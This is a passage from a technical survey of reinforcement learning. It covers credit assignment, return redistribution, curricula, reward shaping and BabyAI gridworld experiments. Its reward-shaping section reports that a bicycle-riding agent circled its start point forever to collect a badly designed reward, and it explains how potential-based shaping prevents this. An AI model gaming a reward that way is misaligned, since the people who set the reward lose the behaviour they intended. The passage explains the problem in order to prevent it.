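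Eligibility traces combine the updates for all values of n. The agent keeps a weight for every state, adds 1 to it on each visit, and multiplies all the weights by γλ at every step, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Each temporal-difference error then changes the value of every state in proportion to its weight. With λ = 0 this is the one-step update, and with λ = 1 it is equivalent to using the full return. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a state the agent visited 10 steps ago has a weight of 0.54, but one it visited 100 steps ago has a weight of only 0.002, so a reward barely changes the earlier state's value. Pignatelli and colleagues find that methods which assign credit purely by closeness in time usually do poorly when effects are delayed.

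### What credit is, and what makes it hard to assign

Credit differs slightly from value. Pignatelli and colleagues define credit as a measure of how much an action influences an outcome. It is a function of the context (usually the current state), the action, and the goal it is judged against. The credit assignment problem is to learn this function from limited experience.

They illustrate the distinction with a task in which the first action alone decides whether the agent will receive the reward. After the right first move, every later action is optimal, but none deserves credit because the agent would have received the reward whatever it did. An agent can therefore solve a task without knowing which of its actions mattered. Many algorithms measure credit by the advantage, which is the expected return after an action minus the average expected return over the actions the policy might have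 taken. In this example, the advantage is correctly 0 for every action after the first.

Pignatelli and colleagues trace the difficulty to three properties of a task.

Depth is the number of steps between an influential action and its outcome, so it is large when the reward comes late. In some tasks the agent still has necessary work to do during those steps, while in others it is only waiting and must learn to ignore whatever it did in that time.

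A task's density is low when few actions influence the return, as with a sparse reward, or when the environment is so random that no action changes the return much. Pignatelli and colleagues measure density by how much knowing an action changes the predicted return, under the policy that makes this change largest. For an agent acting at random on a 20-state cliff walk, knowing the first action gives about a millionth of a bit of information about the outcome.

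Breadth is the number of different paths to the same outcome. Having many paths makes a task easier to solve, but it also makes credit harder to assign because no single decision is necessary. An agent also tends to stop exploring once it has found a few good paths, so it never learns accurate values for the others. The advantage of an action depends on those values.

The cliff walk has depth and low density but no breadth, because only one path succeeds. An open room has a lot of breadth, and most of an agent's steps across it are interchangeable.

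### Redistributing the return

One remedy is to replace the single late reward with rewards at earlier steps, using a model of how the return depends on what the agent did. RUDDER, which Jose Arjona-Medina, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues published in 2019, trains a network with a running memory to process an episode step by step and predict its total return. The new reward for each step is the change in that prediction.

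In the puzzle, the network might predict a return of 0.01 at the start, 0.10 once the agent has the key, 0.60 once the door is open and 1 at the goal. Picking up the key then earns 0.09, opening the door 0.50 and reaching the goal 0.40, while wandering earns nothing. The total is the same as before, and Pignatelli and colleagues explain that the optimal policies are too. In the ideal case, each action has already received its full share, so the expected future reward is 0 in every state and the agent no longer has to deal with a delay.

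RUDDER can use only the information in the episodes it has seen, so its network needs enough successes to learn that the key matters. With four successes, it could pick up the same coincidences that mislead REINFORCE. Its advantage is that it can train on stored episodes repeatedly, and it trains most on those whose returns it predicts worst. The RUDDER paper reports higher scores on Atari games when the method is combined with PPO, most clearly on games with delayed rewards.

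A later method, SECRET (2021), trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to reconstruct the rewards, and treats its attention to each earlier step as credit. What it learns on a family of tasks carries over to new tasks. Another method from 2021, synthetic returns, learns which earlier states predict a later reward, but Pignatelli and colleagues report that it is stable only for a narrow range of settings. They find that redistribution consistently improves on ordinary value learning, but they find no proof that the credit is better.

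### Credit in hindsight

Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed another remedy in 2019, hindsight credit assignment. After an episode ends, the agent asks how probable each of its actions was, given the outcome, and compares this with how probable the action was under its policy. For an outcome with return z, the credit of action a in state s is

[1 − π(a|s) / h(a|s, z)] × z

where h(a|s, z) is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, among the episodes that ended with return z. Suppose the agent picks up the key in 10% of its visits to it, but did so in every successful episode. The credit for picking it up in a successful episode is 1 − 0.1/1 = 0.9. If the agent turns left half the time, in successes and failures alike, the credit for turning left is 1 − 0.5/0.5 = 0. The formula takes no account of how many steps separate the action from the reward.

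The agent has to learn h from experience, and again a handful of successes is not enough. If it turned left by chance in all four of its successes, a naive estimate gives the turn a credit of 0.5. A second version of the method reduces this problem by using later states as outcomes instead of returns. Every episode reaches some state, so the agent can learn which actions lead to which states even from failed attempts.

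Mesnard and colleagues extended the idea to separate skill from luck. In their example, Alice plays football with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is very good and wins them the game. REINFORCE then makes all of Alice's actions more probable. An ordinary baseline doesn't prevent this, because before the game Alice could only assume an average teammate and an even chance of winning. A baseline that accounts for Megan's skill, which Alice learns only afterwards, would have predicted a win, so Alice's own play would get little credit.

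Such a baseline must use only information that is independent of the action in question, because otherwise it would absorb part of the action's effect. Mesnard and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the update remains correct on average and the gap between the return and the baseline varies no more than before. They also describe ways to train a network to extract such information from an episode.

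The most recent work replaces the extracted information with simulated alternatives. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict how a recorded episode would have gone if the agent had acted differently and all the chance events had stayed the same. The average return of these altered episodes serves as the baseline. An ordinary world model simulates the environment from scratch, so it has to predict the chance events too. Kim and colleagues show that their model is easier to learn than an ordinary world model, and leads to better policies, when the surroundings are harder to predict than the effects of the agent's actions. A gridworld whose moves have no random effects is the opposite case, so the method probably helps less there.

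Long tasks with sparse rewards remain hard even with these methods. Sullivan (2025) concludes in *Applying Policy Gradient Methods to Open-Ended Domains* that policy-gradient methods alone are not enough for such tasks, and notes that the projects that trained agents for StarCraft 2, Dota 2, Minecraft and Gran Turismo all used curricula.

### The key-to-door tests

To study credit assignment by itself, researchers need a task in which the agent finds the reward often enough by chance. Hung and colleagues built several such tasks in a first-person 3D environment, and the best known is Key-to-Door. In the first phase, the agent can pick up a key, which earns no reward. It then spends a long phase collecting apples worth 5 points each. In the last phase, it comes to a door that it can open only with the key, and there is a final reward behind the door. The difficulty is connecting the key with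 a reward that comes after many unrelated ones. Exploration is not the obstacle, because an agent that wanders around the first room picks up the key in a small fraction of episodes.

Hung and colleagues derive how the apples interfere. With no discounting, the signal-to-noise ratio of the update that should teach the agent to fetch the key is approximately

(size of the average update)² ÷ (variance of the apple reward × C + variance without apples)

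where C does not depend on the rewards. Once the apples dominate, doubling the variance of their total halves the ratio. The noise here has a different source from that in the model by Motwani and colleagues. There, successes are rare. Here, the return changes from episode to episode for reasons that have nothing to do with the key.

A control experiment rules out memory as the explanation. The agent sees a coloured square for five seconds, collects apples for 30 seconds, and must then pick the same colour from four squares for 10 points. It has to remember the colour but does not have to learn to look for it. An agent with a suitable memory learned the task with γ = 0.96, which reduces a reward 30 seconds away to about a hundred-millionth of its value. Lengthening the apple phase from zero to 60 seconds hardly changed the number of episodes the agent needed to learn the task.

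In the harder version, the agent has to find the square in a two-room maze, and gets no reward for doing so until the end. This delay stayed the same while the value of the apples changed. When the apples were worth nothing, agents with γ close to 1 solved the task. When each apple was worth 1 point, an agent with γ = 0.998 learned more slowly. When each was worth 5 points and their total varied with a standard deviation of about 25, every agent without a special credit mechanism failed to learn to look for the square.

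Key-to-Door gave the same result. A standard agent with no external memory and no discounting learned to fetch the key when the apple reward varied little, and did steadily worse as the researchers increased the variation. A long delay is therefore harmful mainly because varying rewards during it add noise. A task whose only reward comes at the end has no such noise, and the main problem becomes that the agent rarely succeeds.

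Hung and colleagues' own method, Temporal Value Transport, is a form of return redistribution. Their agent stores memories and learns which ones to recall when predicting its reward. At the door, it recalls whether it picked up the key, because that determines the reward it can expect. The algorithm then adds the value predicted at the door, slightly reduced, to the reward at the moment that memory was formed. The agent thus receives an artificial reward for picking up the key, as if the apple phase had not happened.

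This agent solved Key-to-Door reliably where the others did not. In the maze task, it learned faster with rewarding apples than ordinary agents did with worthless ones. It also solved a five-phase task that required fetching a key, opening a door to see a coloured square, and later choosing the matching colour, with an apple phase after each of the first two stages. However, the method can send value back to moments that do not matter, and on one of a set of ordinary tasks the agent did slightly worse with the method than without it. Hung and colleagues also describe the method as slow to learn.

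The total score is a poor measure in such tests because it mostly reflects the apples. Hung and colleagues therefore focus on the reward in the last phase, while Pignatelli and colleagues recommend success rates. Pignatelli and colleagues also suggest testing credit methods on a fixed set of recorded episodes, so that an agent cannot gain by collecting better data. But the credit due to an action depends on what the policy does next, and the recorded episodes come from other policies.

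Gridworld versions take less compute to run, and their correct answers are easier to check. Mesnard and colleagues built low-variance and high-variance versions of Key-to-Door, and Pignatelli and colleagues describe large gains for the hindsight baseline on tasks with delayed effects. Kim and colleagues used a version laid out in a line. In another gridworld, called Triggers, the agent must activate every trigger on the map before the rewards it collects turn from negative to positive. Researchers know in advance that the triggers deserve the credit, so they can check whether a method credits them.

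*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) applies this kind of check to the key-door-goal puzzle. It splits the final reward among the 13 actions of an optimal route on the 5×5 board using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among contributors. Picking up the key at step 3 received about as much credit as opening the door at step 8, although neither action earns an immediate reward.

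How the rest of the credit was divided depended on the agent used for comparison. When that agent acted at random, the steps after the door received less and less credit, because even a random agent often reaches the goal from nearby. Those steps received no credit when the comparison agent already knew how to walk to the goal. The experiment measured credit along a route that was already optimal, so it does not show whether an agent would learn the puzzle faster with this measure.

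## Theory: what a curriculum changes

A curriculum can keep the number of attempts from growing exponentially with the length of the task, because it replaces one very unlikely success with a series of likely ones. In the blind cliff walk, if the agent starts at the last of the N states instead of the first, a single right action earns the reward, and the agent finds it within two attempts on average. Next it starts one state earlier, where it has to find one new action and then repeat the one it knows. However far back the start moves, only one action is unknown at each stage, so the chance of success stays at about one half.

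A successful attempt takes at most N steps and there are N states to learn, so learning them all takes on the order of N² steps. For 20 states, that is about 400 steps, whereas random play from the first state needs about a million attempts. For 40 states, it is about 1,600 steps, whereas random play needs about 1.1 trillion attempts.

Credit assignment also becomes easier. The new action always leads to a state the agent has already mastered, so an agent that learns values knows that state's value. It can evaluate the action without waiting for the reward to propagate back from the end of the walk.

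The argument assumes that the agent performs every learned action perfectly. If it gets each one right only 90% of the time, its chance of success from the first of 20 states falls from 50% to about 7%, and from the first of 40 states to less than 1%. The number of attempts needed then grows exponentially again, unless the agent learns each action more reliably as the walk gets longer.

Salimans and Chen take the late starting states from a recording of one successful attempt. On the cliff walk, the agent later passes through the same states because there is only one path. In a video game, it rarely reaches exactly the recorded states, because its actions are partly random and it acts at different intervals from the person who made the recording. It therefore has to apply what it learned in the recorded states to similar ones.

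### Training in order of length

The cliff walk is a toy problem, but a more general argument gives the same kind of saving. It uses the H-step model of Motwani and colleagues, in which the signal-to-noise ratio of an update is roughly the number of successes in the batch. They write qₖ, the probability of getting step k right, as p × σₖ. Here p is the agent's reliability on a single step in isolation, such as one arithmetic problem, and σₖ is the extra reliability it needs at depth k, for example to carry earlier results forward correctly.

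Training on single steps raises p but does not change any σₖ. If each σₖ is 0.9, an agent that performs single steps perfectly (p = 1) still completes a ten-step task only 39% of the time, so some of the training has to be on longer tasks.

Their curriculum trains on tasks of length 1, then 2, and so on up to H, always with a single reward at the end. The agent moves on when it gets the newest step right with probability at least 1 − ε. The designer chooses ε so that (1 − ε)ᴴ is at least c, the success rate wanted on the full task. For a 50% success rate over 50 steps, each step must reach 98.6%. The proof then runs roughly as follows:

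1. The agent has mastered the steps before k, so it reaches step k in at least a fraction c of its attempts, however long the full task is.
2. Its success rate at length k is therefore at least c × qₖ, which does not shrink as H grows.
3. The noisiest moment of each stage comes at its end, when the agent seldom gets step k wrong. The signal-to-noise ratio is then about N × ε, which is roughly the number of failures at step k in a batch of N attempts. An agent that nearly always succeeds learns from its rare failures, just as one that nearly always fails learns from its rare successes.
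4. To keep the ratio constant, N must grow in proportion to 1/ε, and 1/ε grows in proportion to H.

The table gives approximate batch sizes for a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, with a target success rate of 50%. The last column assumes that the agent starts out 80% reliable on every step.

| Steps in the task | Reliability needed per step | Attempts per update, curriculum | Attempts per update, full task from the start |
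|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96.6% | 2,900 | 8,700 |
| 50 | 98.6% | 7,300 | 7 million |
| 100 | 99.3% | 14,500 | 490 billion |

The figures in the last column apply at the start of training and fall as the agent improves. The curriculum also has H stages, so its total experience grows at least with the square of H. The total is still polynomial in H, provided the agent can keep improving at a reasonable rate as it approaches the threshold.

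Motwani and colleagues compare this with a dense reward that gives 1 after every step as long as everything so far is right. The required batch again grows linearly with H, so in this model a curriculum with rewards only at the end scales as well as step-by-step rewards. However, the curriculum requires a way to check the result of a task of every length. In a chain of arithmetic problems this takes no extra work, because the answer to the third problem is also the answer to the three-problem chain. For a long program or a mathematical proof, there may be no automatic check of the first third.

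The theorem rests on assumptions that may not hold in real training. One is that every depth has its own parameters, so practice on short tasks cannot change σₖ at greater depths. In a network with shared weights, such practice may interfere with later steps, or it may improve them directly, in which case the curriculum does better than the theorem predicts.

It also assumes that the agent does not forget. Motwani and colleagues justify this by pointing out that each short task is the beginning of the next longer one, so an agent that fails an early step loses its reward at every later stage. This justification does not apply to a curriculum of separate subtasks, such as a room with only a key followed by a room with only a locked door, because the agent stops practising picking up the key once it moves on.

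The mastery threshold also assumes that the agent can reach a success rate of 1 − ε at every step. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) uses the block-building game Minecraft, where one task is to collect wood that grows only in jungles. An agent that starts in a jungle one time in five cannot succeed more than 20% of the time, however well it plays, so a curriculum that required 98% success before moving on would never get past this task.

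Lastly, each step starts with a reliability bounded away from 0. If the agent has no chance of getting step k right, mastering the first k − 1 steps doesn't help it.

A model that does not give each depth its own parameters also supports the claim about direct training. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies a small transformer that must apply L operations to a starting state in the right order and earns a reward only if the final state is correct. The network already carries out each operation perfectly and has to learn which one comes next. The operations are such that a wrong order almost never gives the right result, so a reward is good evidence that the network followed the right path. A policy-gradient method provably learns short problems, but beyond a critical length the gradient of an untrained network is exponentially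 small and training makes practically no progress.

### How close neighbouring tasks must be

A curriculum needs each task to prepare the agent for the next. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2023) make this condition precise in *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum*. They consider a sequence of tasks in one environment that differ only in their rewards, such as reaching goals at increasing distances. Their method, ROLLIN, carries the policy from each task to the next. It also starts a fraction β of the episodes in states that the previous task's best policy visits, and the rest at the usual start.

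In practice, the agent reaches these states by following its previous policy for a random number of steps before it starts to explore for the new goal. This avoids the difficulty with recorded states, because the agent practises only from states it can reach by itself. The method also doesn't need a simulator that can restore a saved position.

For an environment with S states and K tasks after the first, Li and colleagues prove that a policy-gradient method with ROLLIN needs on the order of K × S updates, with S³ samples for each. An earlier guarantee for the same kind of method, starting from an arbitrary policy, had a number of updates that grows as S to the power 2S³, which is 10²⁰⁰⁰ for ten states. No one expects training to take that long, so the comparison shows how much easier a curriculum makes the analysis, but little about how much faster a real agent would learn.

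The proof works because the agent never starts a task from a poor policy. If it uses the old policy on the new task, its loss compared with the best policy is at most

2 × (largest change in reward) / (1 − γ)²

When this loss is small enough, the agent begins close to the best policy, where policy-gradient methods learn in polynomial time. To guarantee this, Li and colleagues require neighbouring tasks to differ by at most an amount of order 1/S². With γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies the change in reward by 20,000, so neighbouring tasks must be very similar. They also need a nearly optimal policy for the first task, which is easy to get by placing the first goal at the agent's starting position.

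A sparse reward does not strictly satisfy the condition. If the reward is 1 on the goal tile and 0 elsewhere, moving the goal by one tile drops the reward on the old tile from 1 to 0. In the gridworld that Li and colleagues use to test the theory, the agent therefore receives a reward whenever it is within a few tiles of the goal, so the rewarded areas of neighbouring goals overlap.

That gridworld has 12 × 12 tiles in four rooms, and 17 goals lead from the agent's corner to a distant tile. The agent moves on to the next goal once it reaches the current one more than half the time. Both versions of the agent followed this curriculum, but only one also used ROLLIN's starting states. In the harder reward setting, the plain curriculum covered 50% or 86% of the path after 50,000 updates, depending on how strongly the researchers encouraged random actions, while ROLLIN covered 56% or 100%. The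 extra starting states helped, but most of the progress came from the curriculum.

Their experiment with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze gives some evidence that the spacing of tasks matters. When goals were one twenty-fourth of the path apart and training was weighted towards recent experience, the robot covered 82% of the path in 3 million steps, compared with 38% when goals were twice as far apart. ROLLIN raised these figures to 92% and 55%. In some other versions of the experiment, the spacing made much less difference.

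A schedule can also use the agent's success rate to set the distance between tasks. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) does this for tasks that the agent must complete within a strict budget, such as a number of steps. The schedule picks the tightest budget under which the current policy still succeeds at a chosen rate, and tightens it as the agent improves. One set of attempts is enough to find that budget, because an attempt that succeeded in 60 steps would also have succeeded under any larger budget.

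On a task shaped like a binary tree of depth H, Tzannetos and colleagues prove that this schedule needs on the order of H³ attempts, whereas training under the final budget from the start needs exponentially many in H. Relaxing the budget cannot help an agent that never succeeds even without a budget.

### Mixing tasks without putting them in order

An agent can get much of the benefit of a curriculum without any schedule. *Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a long hallway with one goal at the far end. An agent that explores by occasionally replacing its preferred action with a random one needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the hallway's length to find that goal. Suppose there is also a goal at every intermediate position, each as a separate task. An agent that can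 reach position 19 then needs to follow its policy for 19 steps and happen to take one more step forward. If it acts randomly one time in 20, this happens about once in 106 attempts.

By this reasoning, with the tasks in the right order, a 20-step task takes about 1,100 attempts in total and a 40-step task about 4,300. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that every deterministic task with a sparse reward has a curriculum of H tasks that a randomly exploring agent can complete in a number of episodes that grows with A × H², where A is the number of actions. However, the designer can construct this curriculum only if they already know the best path.

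Their algorithm without a task order works on every task in each round. For each task, it picks a policy at random from the agent's policies for all the tasks, adds some random actions, and plays one episode. It then uses the episode as training data for the task it was played on. Eventually the agent tries its policy for position 19 on position 20 and makes the same discovery it would have made with a curriculum.

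If the best curriculum over M tasks takes C episodes, the algorithm needs at most about M² × C episodes. One factor of M comes from spending episodes on every task, and the other from picking the useful policy only one time in M. On the 20-step hallway this bound is about 430,000 episodes, less than half of what random play would need. On the 40-step hallway the bound is 7 million episodes, while random play would need 1.1 trillion.

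This works only if the tasks are diverse enough. Whenever the agent's policy for one task is not good enough, slightly randomised versions of its policies for the other tasks must visit the states that a better policy would use. One way to guarantee this is to have a separate task for every state at every time step, but that requires many tasks when there are many possible goals. A 12 × 12 board with a limit of 50 steps would need 7,200 tasks.

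Kanitscheider and colleagues argue for ordering the tasks by difficulty. Suppose there are N tasks of increasing difficulty, and an agent that has mastered one can learn the next but not the one after. At any time it can learn something new from only one task, and under uniform sampling only 1/N of its experience comes from that task. If learning that task takes 100 attempts per batch, uniform sampling with 50 tasks needs batches of 5,000. The other 49 tasks may also add noise. Similarly, in Motwani and colleagues' model, training on a uniform mixture of lengths takes about H times as long as training with the curriculum.

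Adding the intermediate tasks avoids an exponential amount of training, and ordering them saves a further factor that is polynomial in the number of tasks. This second saving can still determine whether a project is practical, for example if it shortens a training run from 50 days to one.

Ordinary uniform sampling can also do worse than Xu and colleagues' algorithm for a practical reason. An agent given a new goal normally follows its policy for that goal, which may be useless, instead of its policy for a neighbouring goal it has already learned. Kanitscheider and colleagues observe that the agent does not know which of its old skills applies to the new goal, so they add a bonus reward for anything the agent cannot yet do reliably, whatever its current goal.

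The 1/N argument is weaker when several tasks can be learned at once. Huang and colleagues prove that a network trained on a mixture of lengths then learns the short problems first, without an imposed order, and that these keep providing a signal until slightly longer ones become learnable. Learning progresses smoothly if each length is at most a constant factor longer than the one before. If the lengths are far apart, the success rate stays flat for a long time before it jumps.

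A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the network solves ten-step problems 90% of the time and every step is equally reliable. It then solves 20-step problems 81% of the time and 100-step problems 35% of the time, so it can learn from both. It solves 1,000-step problems about once in 38,000 attempts. If the training set contains only ten-step and 1,000-step problems, the network has little left to learn from the short ones and almost never solves the long ones.

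### Curricula compared with extra rewards

Another way to help an agent on a long task is reward shaping, which makes the reward denser. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the risk of rewarding the wrong behaviour with a bicycle that loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 at its destination. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. A move forward and a move back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 point in total, so without discounting the bicycle earns the most by going in circles forever. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that this happened to an agent learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

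Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that is safe. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for a move from s to s′ adds the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Shaping gives the agent extra reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and takes that reward away when it returns. In the bicycle example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road add 3 points for each move forward and subtract 3 for each move back, so the agent gets no extra reward for riding in a loop.

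This works in general because the potentials in the extra rewards cancel out over an episode. Each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. If the potential at the end of the episode is 0, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent's actions cannot change this number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other form of added reward can change the best policy in some environment, unless the designer makes further assumptions about the environment.

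In the key-door-goal puzzle, potentials remove the incentive to keep dropping the key and picking it up. With a potential of 0.1 for holding the key, 0.2 for having opened the door and 0 at the end of the episode, dropping the key subtracts the 0.1 that picking it up added. Reaching the goal also subtracts 0.2, so with no discounting a successful episode still gives a total reward of exactly 1.

How much shaping helps depends on the potential. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. The agent could then tell immediately which action is best, so the task's horizon would in effect be one step. Designers don't know this value in advance, but they can estimate it roughly from the distance to the goal or the number of subtasks completed. In a gridworld where the agent must collect four flags in order before going to the goal, Ng and colleagues raised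 the potential by about a fifth of the journey's estimated length for each flag collected.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent learning action values makes the same updates with potential-based shaping as it would without shaping if its initial value estimates included the potential. This kind of shaping therefore amounts to a better first guess of those values. A curriculum also gives the agent a better starting point for the target task, but the agent gets it through practice, so nobody has to estimate the values.

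Plain rewards for subtasks remain common despite the risk. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes of RL in robotics have used direct shaping rewards without the guarantee, and studies that reported faster learning with potentials mostly used gridworlds or other small systems. A curriculum of subtasks can also be risky. Its early stages reward the agent for fetching the key, and if training on the target task is too short or explores too little, the agent may keep a habit that helped only with the subtask.

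### Conditions to test before relying on a curriculum

The theoretical results above depend on a few properties of the tasks, and a designer can measure each of them during training.

The agent must sometimes succeed at the next task before training on it. A designer can measure how often it does by running the current policy on that task. In the model by Motwani and colleagues, an update needs about ten successes to be nearly as good as one without noise, so a success rate of 1% requires batches of about 1,000 attempts, and a rate of 0.01% requires about 100,000. If the agent never succeeds in several thousand attempts, the designer needs an intermediate task, a starting point closer to the goal or a larger batch. If the success rate is close to 100%, the agent can probably skip the task.

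The agent must also keep its earlier skills, because its chance of finishing a long task is the product of its chances of completing each stage. An agent that completes each of ten stages 99% of the time finishes the whole task about 90% of the time. If two of the stages slip to 70%, it finishes only about 45% of the time. Testing the agent on old tasks while it trains on new ones shows whether it is losing skills. Continuing to practise old tasks prevents this, though it takes up some of the training experience. Kanitscheider and colleagues' agent forgot many tasks and relearned them in cycles when their curriculum favoured only tasks on which it was improving. Also favouring tasks on which it was getting worse solved the problem.

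Finally, the states in which one subtask ends must resemble those from which the agent practised the next. Suppose the agent learns to open the door in episodes that start with the key in hand and the door straight ahead. When it later picks up the key in a far corner, facing a wall, it is in a situation it has never practised. It could succeed at each subtask in 95% of practice episodes and still almost never finish the puzzle. The success rate on the second subtask should therefore be measured from the states in which the first leaves the agent. If this is much lower than the success rate from the practice starts, the agent should begin some of its practice by carrying out the first subtask itself, as it does in ROLLIN.

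## Experiments in gridworlds

In a gridworld, a researcher can decide exactly which subtasks make up a task, and can run an experiment many times. For these reasons, Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) built *BabyAI*, a set of 19 gridworld tasks called levels. Each level requires one or more of 13 skills, such as finding a way through a maze of rooms, unlocking a door, or understanding an instruction to pick something up. The easiest level requires a single skill, crossing a 6×6 room to the only object in it, and the hardest, BossLevel, requires all 13. A scripted bot can solve every level and so provide unlimited correct demonstrations, and the simulator runs at more than 3,000 steps a second on a laptop.

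Gridworld results are weaker evidence about vision and scale. A BabyAI agent receives the 49 tiles in front of it as numbers for object type, colour and state rather than as an image, so it doesn't have to learn what a key looks like. The tasks are also fairly short, since the bot needs about 5 steps on the easiest levels and 110 on the longest. Even so, the BabyAI experiments used 20 to 50 graphics processors for two weeks.

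### Pretraining on an easier BabyAI level

The best-known curriculum results from BabyAI come from agents trained by imitation learning instead of rewards. Each agent learns to predict the bot's action at every step of recorded episodes. It doesn't have to find a reward or work out which actions earned it, so the experiments test only whether skills from one level carry over to another.

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues first trained the agent on one or two base levels, then trained it on a target level and estimated how many demonstrations it needed to succeed in 99% of missions. They compared this with an agent trained only on the target level. For each estimate, they trained on datasets of increasing size and fitted a curve to the results, which gave a 99% credible interval.

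The base level in most of the pairings was GoToLocal, where the agent must walk to a named object among several in one room. GoTo is the same task in a maze of nine rooms. GoToObjMaze also uses a maze, but with only one object. In PickupLoc, the agent must pick up an object that the instruction may identify by its position, such as the ball behind the agent. In PutNextLocal, it must put one object next to another. The table gives demonstrations in thousands, and the last column compares the midpoints of the intervals.

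| Base level | Target level | Without pretraining | With pretraining | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | GoTo | 341–409 | 183–216 | −47% |
| GoToObjMaze | GoTo | 341–409 | 444–602 | +39% |
| GoToLocal and GoToObjMaze | GoTo | 341–409 | 173–216 | −48% |
| GoToLocal | PickupLoc | 204–241 | 71–89 | −64% |
| GoToLocal | PutNextLocal | 245–323 | 188–231 | −26% |

The four pairings that included GoToLocal all saved demonstrations. Pretraining only on the maze level, GoToObjMaze, didn't help, and it probably did harm, since the two intervals don't overlap. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, because GoTo takes place in the same kind of maze. A likely reason is that GoToObjMaze has only one object, so the agent can solve it without reading the instruction and may learn to ignore the instruction, which it needs in GoTo. Adding the maze level to GoToLocal made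 practically no difference.

These figures count only demonstrations of the target level. An agent needs another 148,000 to 193,000 to learn GoToLocal from scratch. If the pretraining used about that many, the total for GoTo is roughly 370,000, the same as without pretraining, and the totals for PickupLoc and PutNextLocal are higher than without it. Pretraining reduces the total number of demonstrations when the same base level is used for several targets. Learning all three targets this way would take about 660,000 demonstrations, compared with 880,000 from scratch.

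Because every agent had to reach 99%, the experiment doesn't measure final performance. It also leaves out the levels where final performance was poor. With a million demonstrations and no curriculum, the agent solved 77% of missions on BossLevel and 87% on GoToImpUnlock, where it has to work out for itself that a door needs a key.

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained agents with PPO on six levels, rewarding only completed missions, and ran each experiment ten times. These agents needed roughly two to ten times as many episodes as agents trained by imitation needed demonstrations. GoToLocal took 0.9 to 1.1 million episodes and PutNextLocal took 2.2 to 2.7 million, although the bot solves PutNextLocal in 12 steps on average. None of these runs used a curriculum.

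In *Mastering emergent language*, Mul, Bouchacourt and Bruni (2019) trained expert agents on reward with PPO, but then had new agents imitate the experts, so their transfer results again concern imitation. An agent that had first practised PickupLoc learned PutNextLocal faster than one that started from scratch. They also trained a guide, a second agent that sends the learner a two-symbol message at every step. A guide trained only on GoToLocal sped up a new learner on PickupLoc by about as much as pretraining the learner itself on GoToLocal did.

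### Training backwards from the goal

Srinivasan, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2019), in *Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations*, tested a curriculum on BabyAI with reward. They recorded 1,000 demonstrations by the bot on each level. The agent began its episodes one step before the end of a demonstration. Each time its success rate passed a threshold, the starting point moved back one step, until the agent could start anywhere. One version kept the threshold at 90%, and another raised it from 70% to 99% during training.

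An agent acting at random became much less likely to reach the goal, and so the reward, as its starting point moved farther away. From one step away, it reached the goal in 34% of attempts on GoToLocal and 27% on PutNextLocal. From five steps away, it succeeded in 3% of attempts on GoToLocal and 0.01% on PutNextLocal.

The baseline was PPO with the same reward and the usual starting points. The table gives the millions of steps each method needed to reach 99% success, or 95% on the last three levels, which have many rooms. The figures for the curriculum average its two versions and include the steps spent on its early stages. The longest demonstration sets the number of stages.

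| Level | Longest demonstration (steps) | PPO | Backwards curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | 23 | 13.8 | 14.0 |
| PickupLocal | 23 | 17.8 | 20.5 |
| PutNextLocal | 56 | 80.4 | 58.1 |
| UnlockPickup | 31 | not solved | 1.5 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 47 | not solved | 2.6 |
| UnlockPickupDist | 68 | not solved | 36.6 |
| Open | 186 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| GoTo | 208 | 57.8 | 78.8 |
| Pickup | 209 | 76.2 | not solved |

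On the simplest levels, the curriculum did not reduce the number of steps needed. PPO finds the reward there by chance often enough to learn without a curriculum, and an agent that needs only two or three kinds of action has little to learn in stages. On PickupLoc, the curriculum more than doubled the steps needed, from 9.5 million to 20.5 million.

The three levels with a locked door gave the opposite result. PPO alone never solved them, while the curriculum solved two of them in under 3 million steps. The theory predicts this pattern for an exploration failure.

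The curriculum failed on the large mazes. GoTo took 36% more steps with it than without, and PPO could solve Pickup only without it. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't work when demonstrations are very long. The length of the longest demonstrations separates the tasks where the curriculum worked from those where it failed better than the average length does. The bot needs 35 steps on average for BlockedUnlockPickup, where the curriculum worked, and 30 for Open, where it didn't. On the mazes, the curriculum had more than 180 stages and ended so late that PPO had already overtaken it.

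Srinivasan and colleagues tried to shorten the curriculum by merging stages in groups of five or ten, or in groups that doubled in size, but this helped very little. They suspect that the starting positions within a merged stage were too varied. An agent placed in the middle of a maze also has no memory of the rooms it would normally have passed through, so they suggest giving it the observations from the first part of the demonstration. The number of demonstrations mattered much less. On PutNextLocal, agents learned about as fast with 100 demonstrations as with 2,000.

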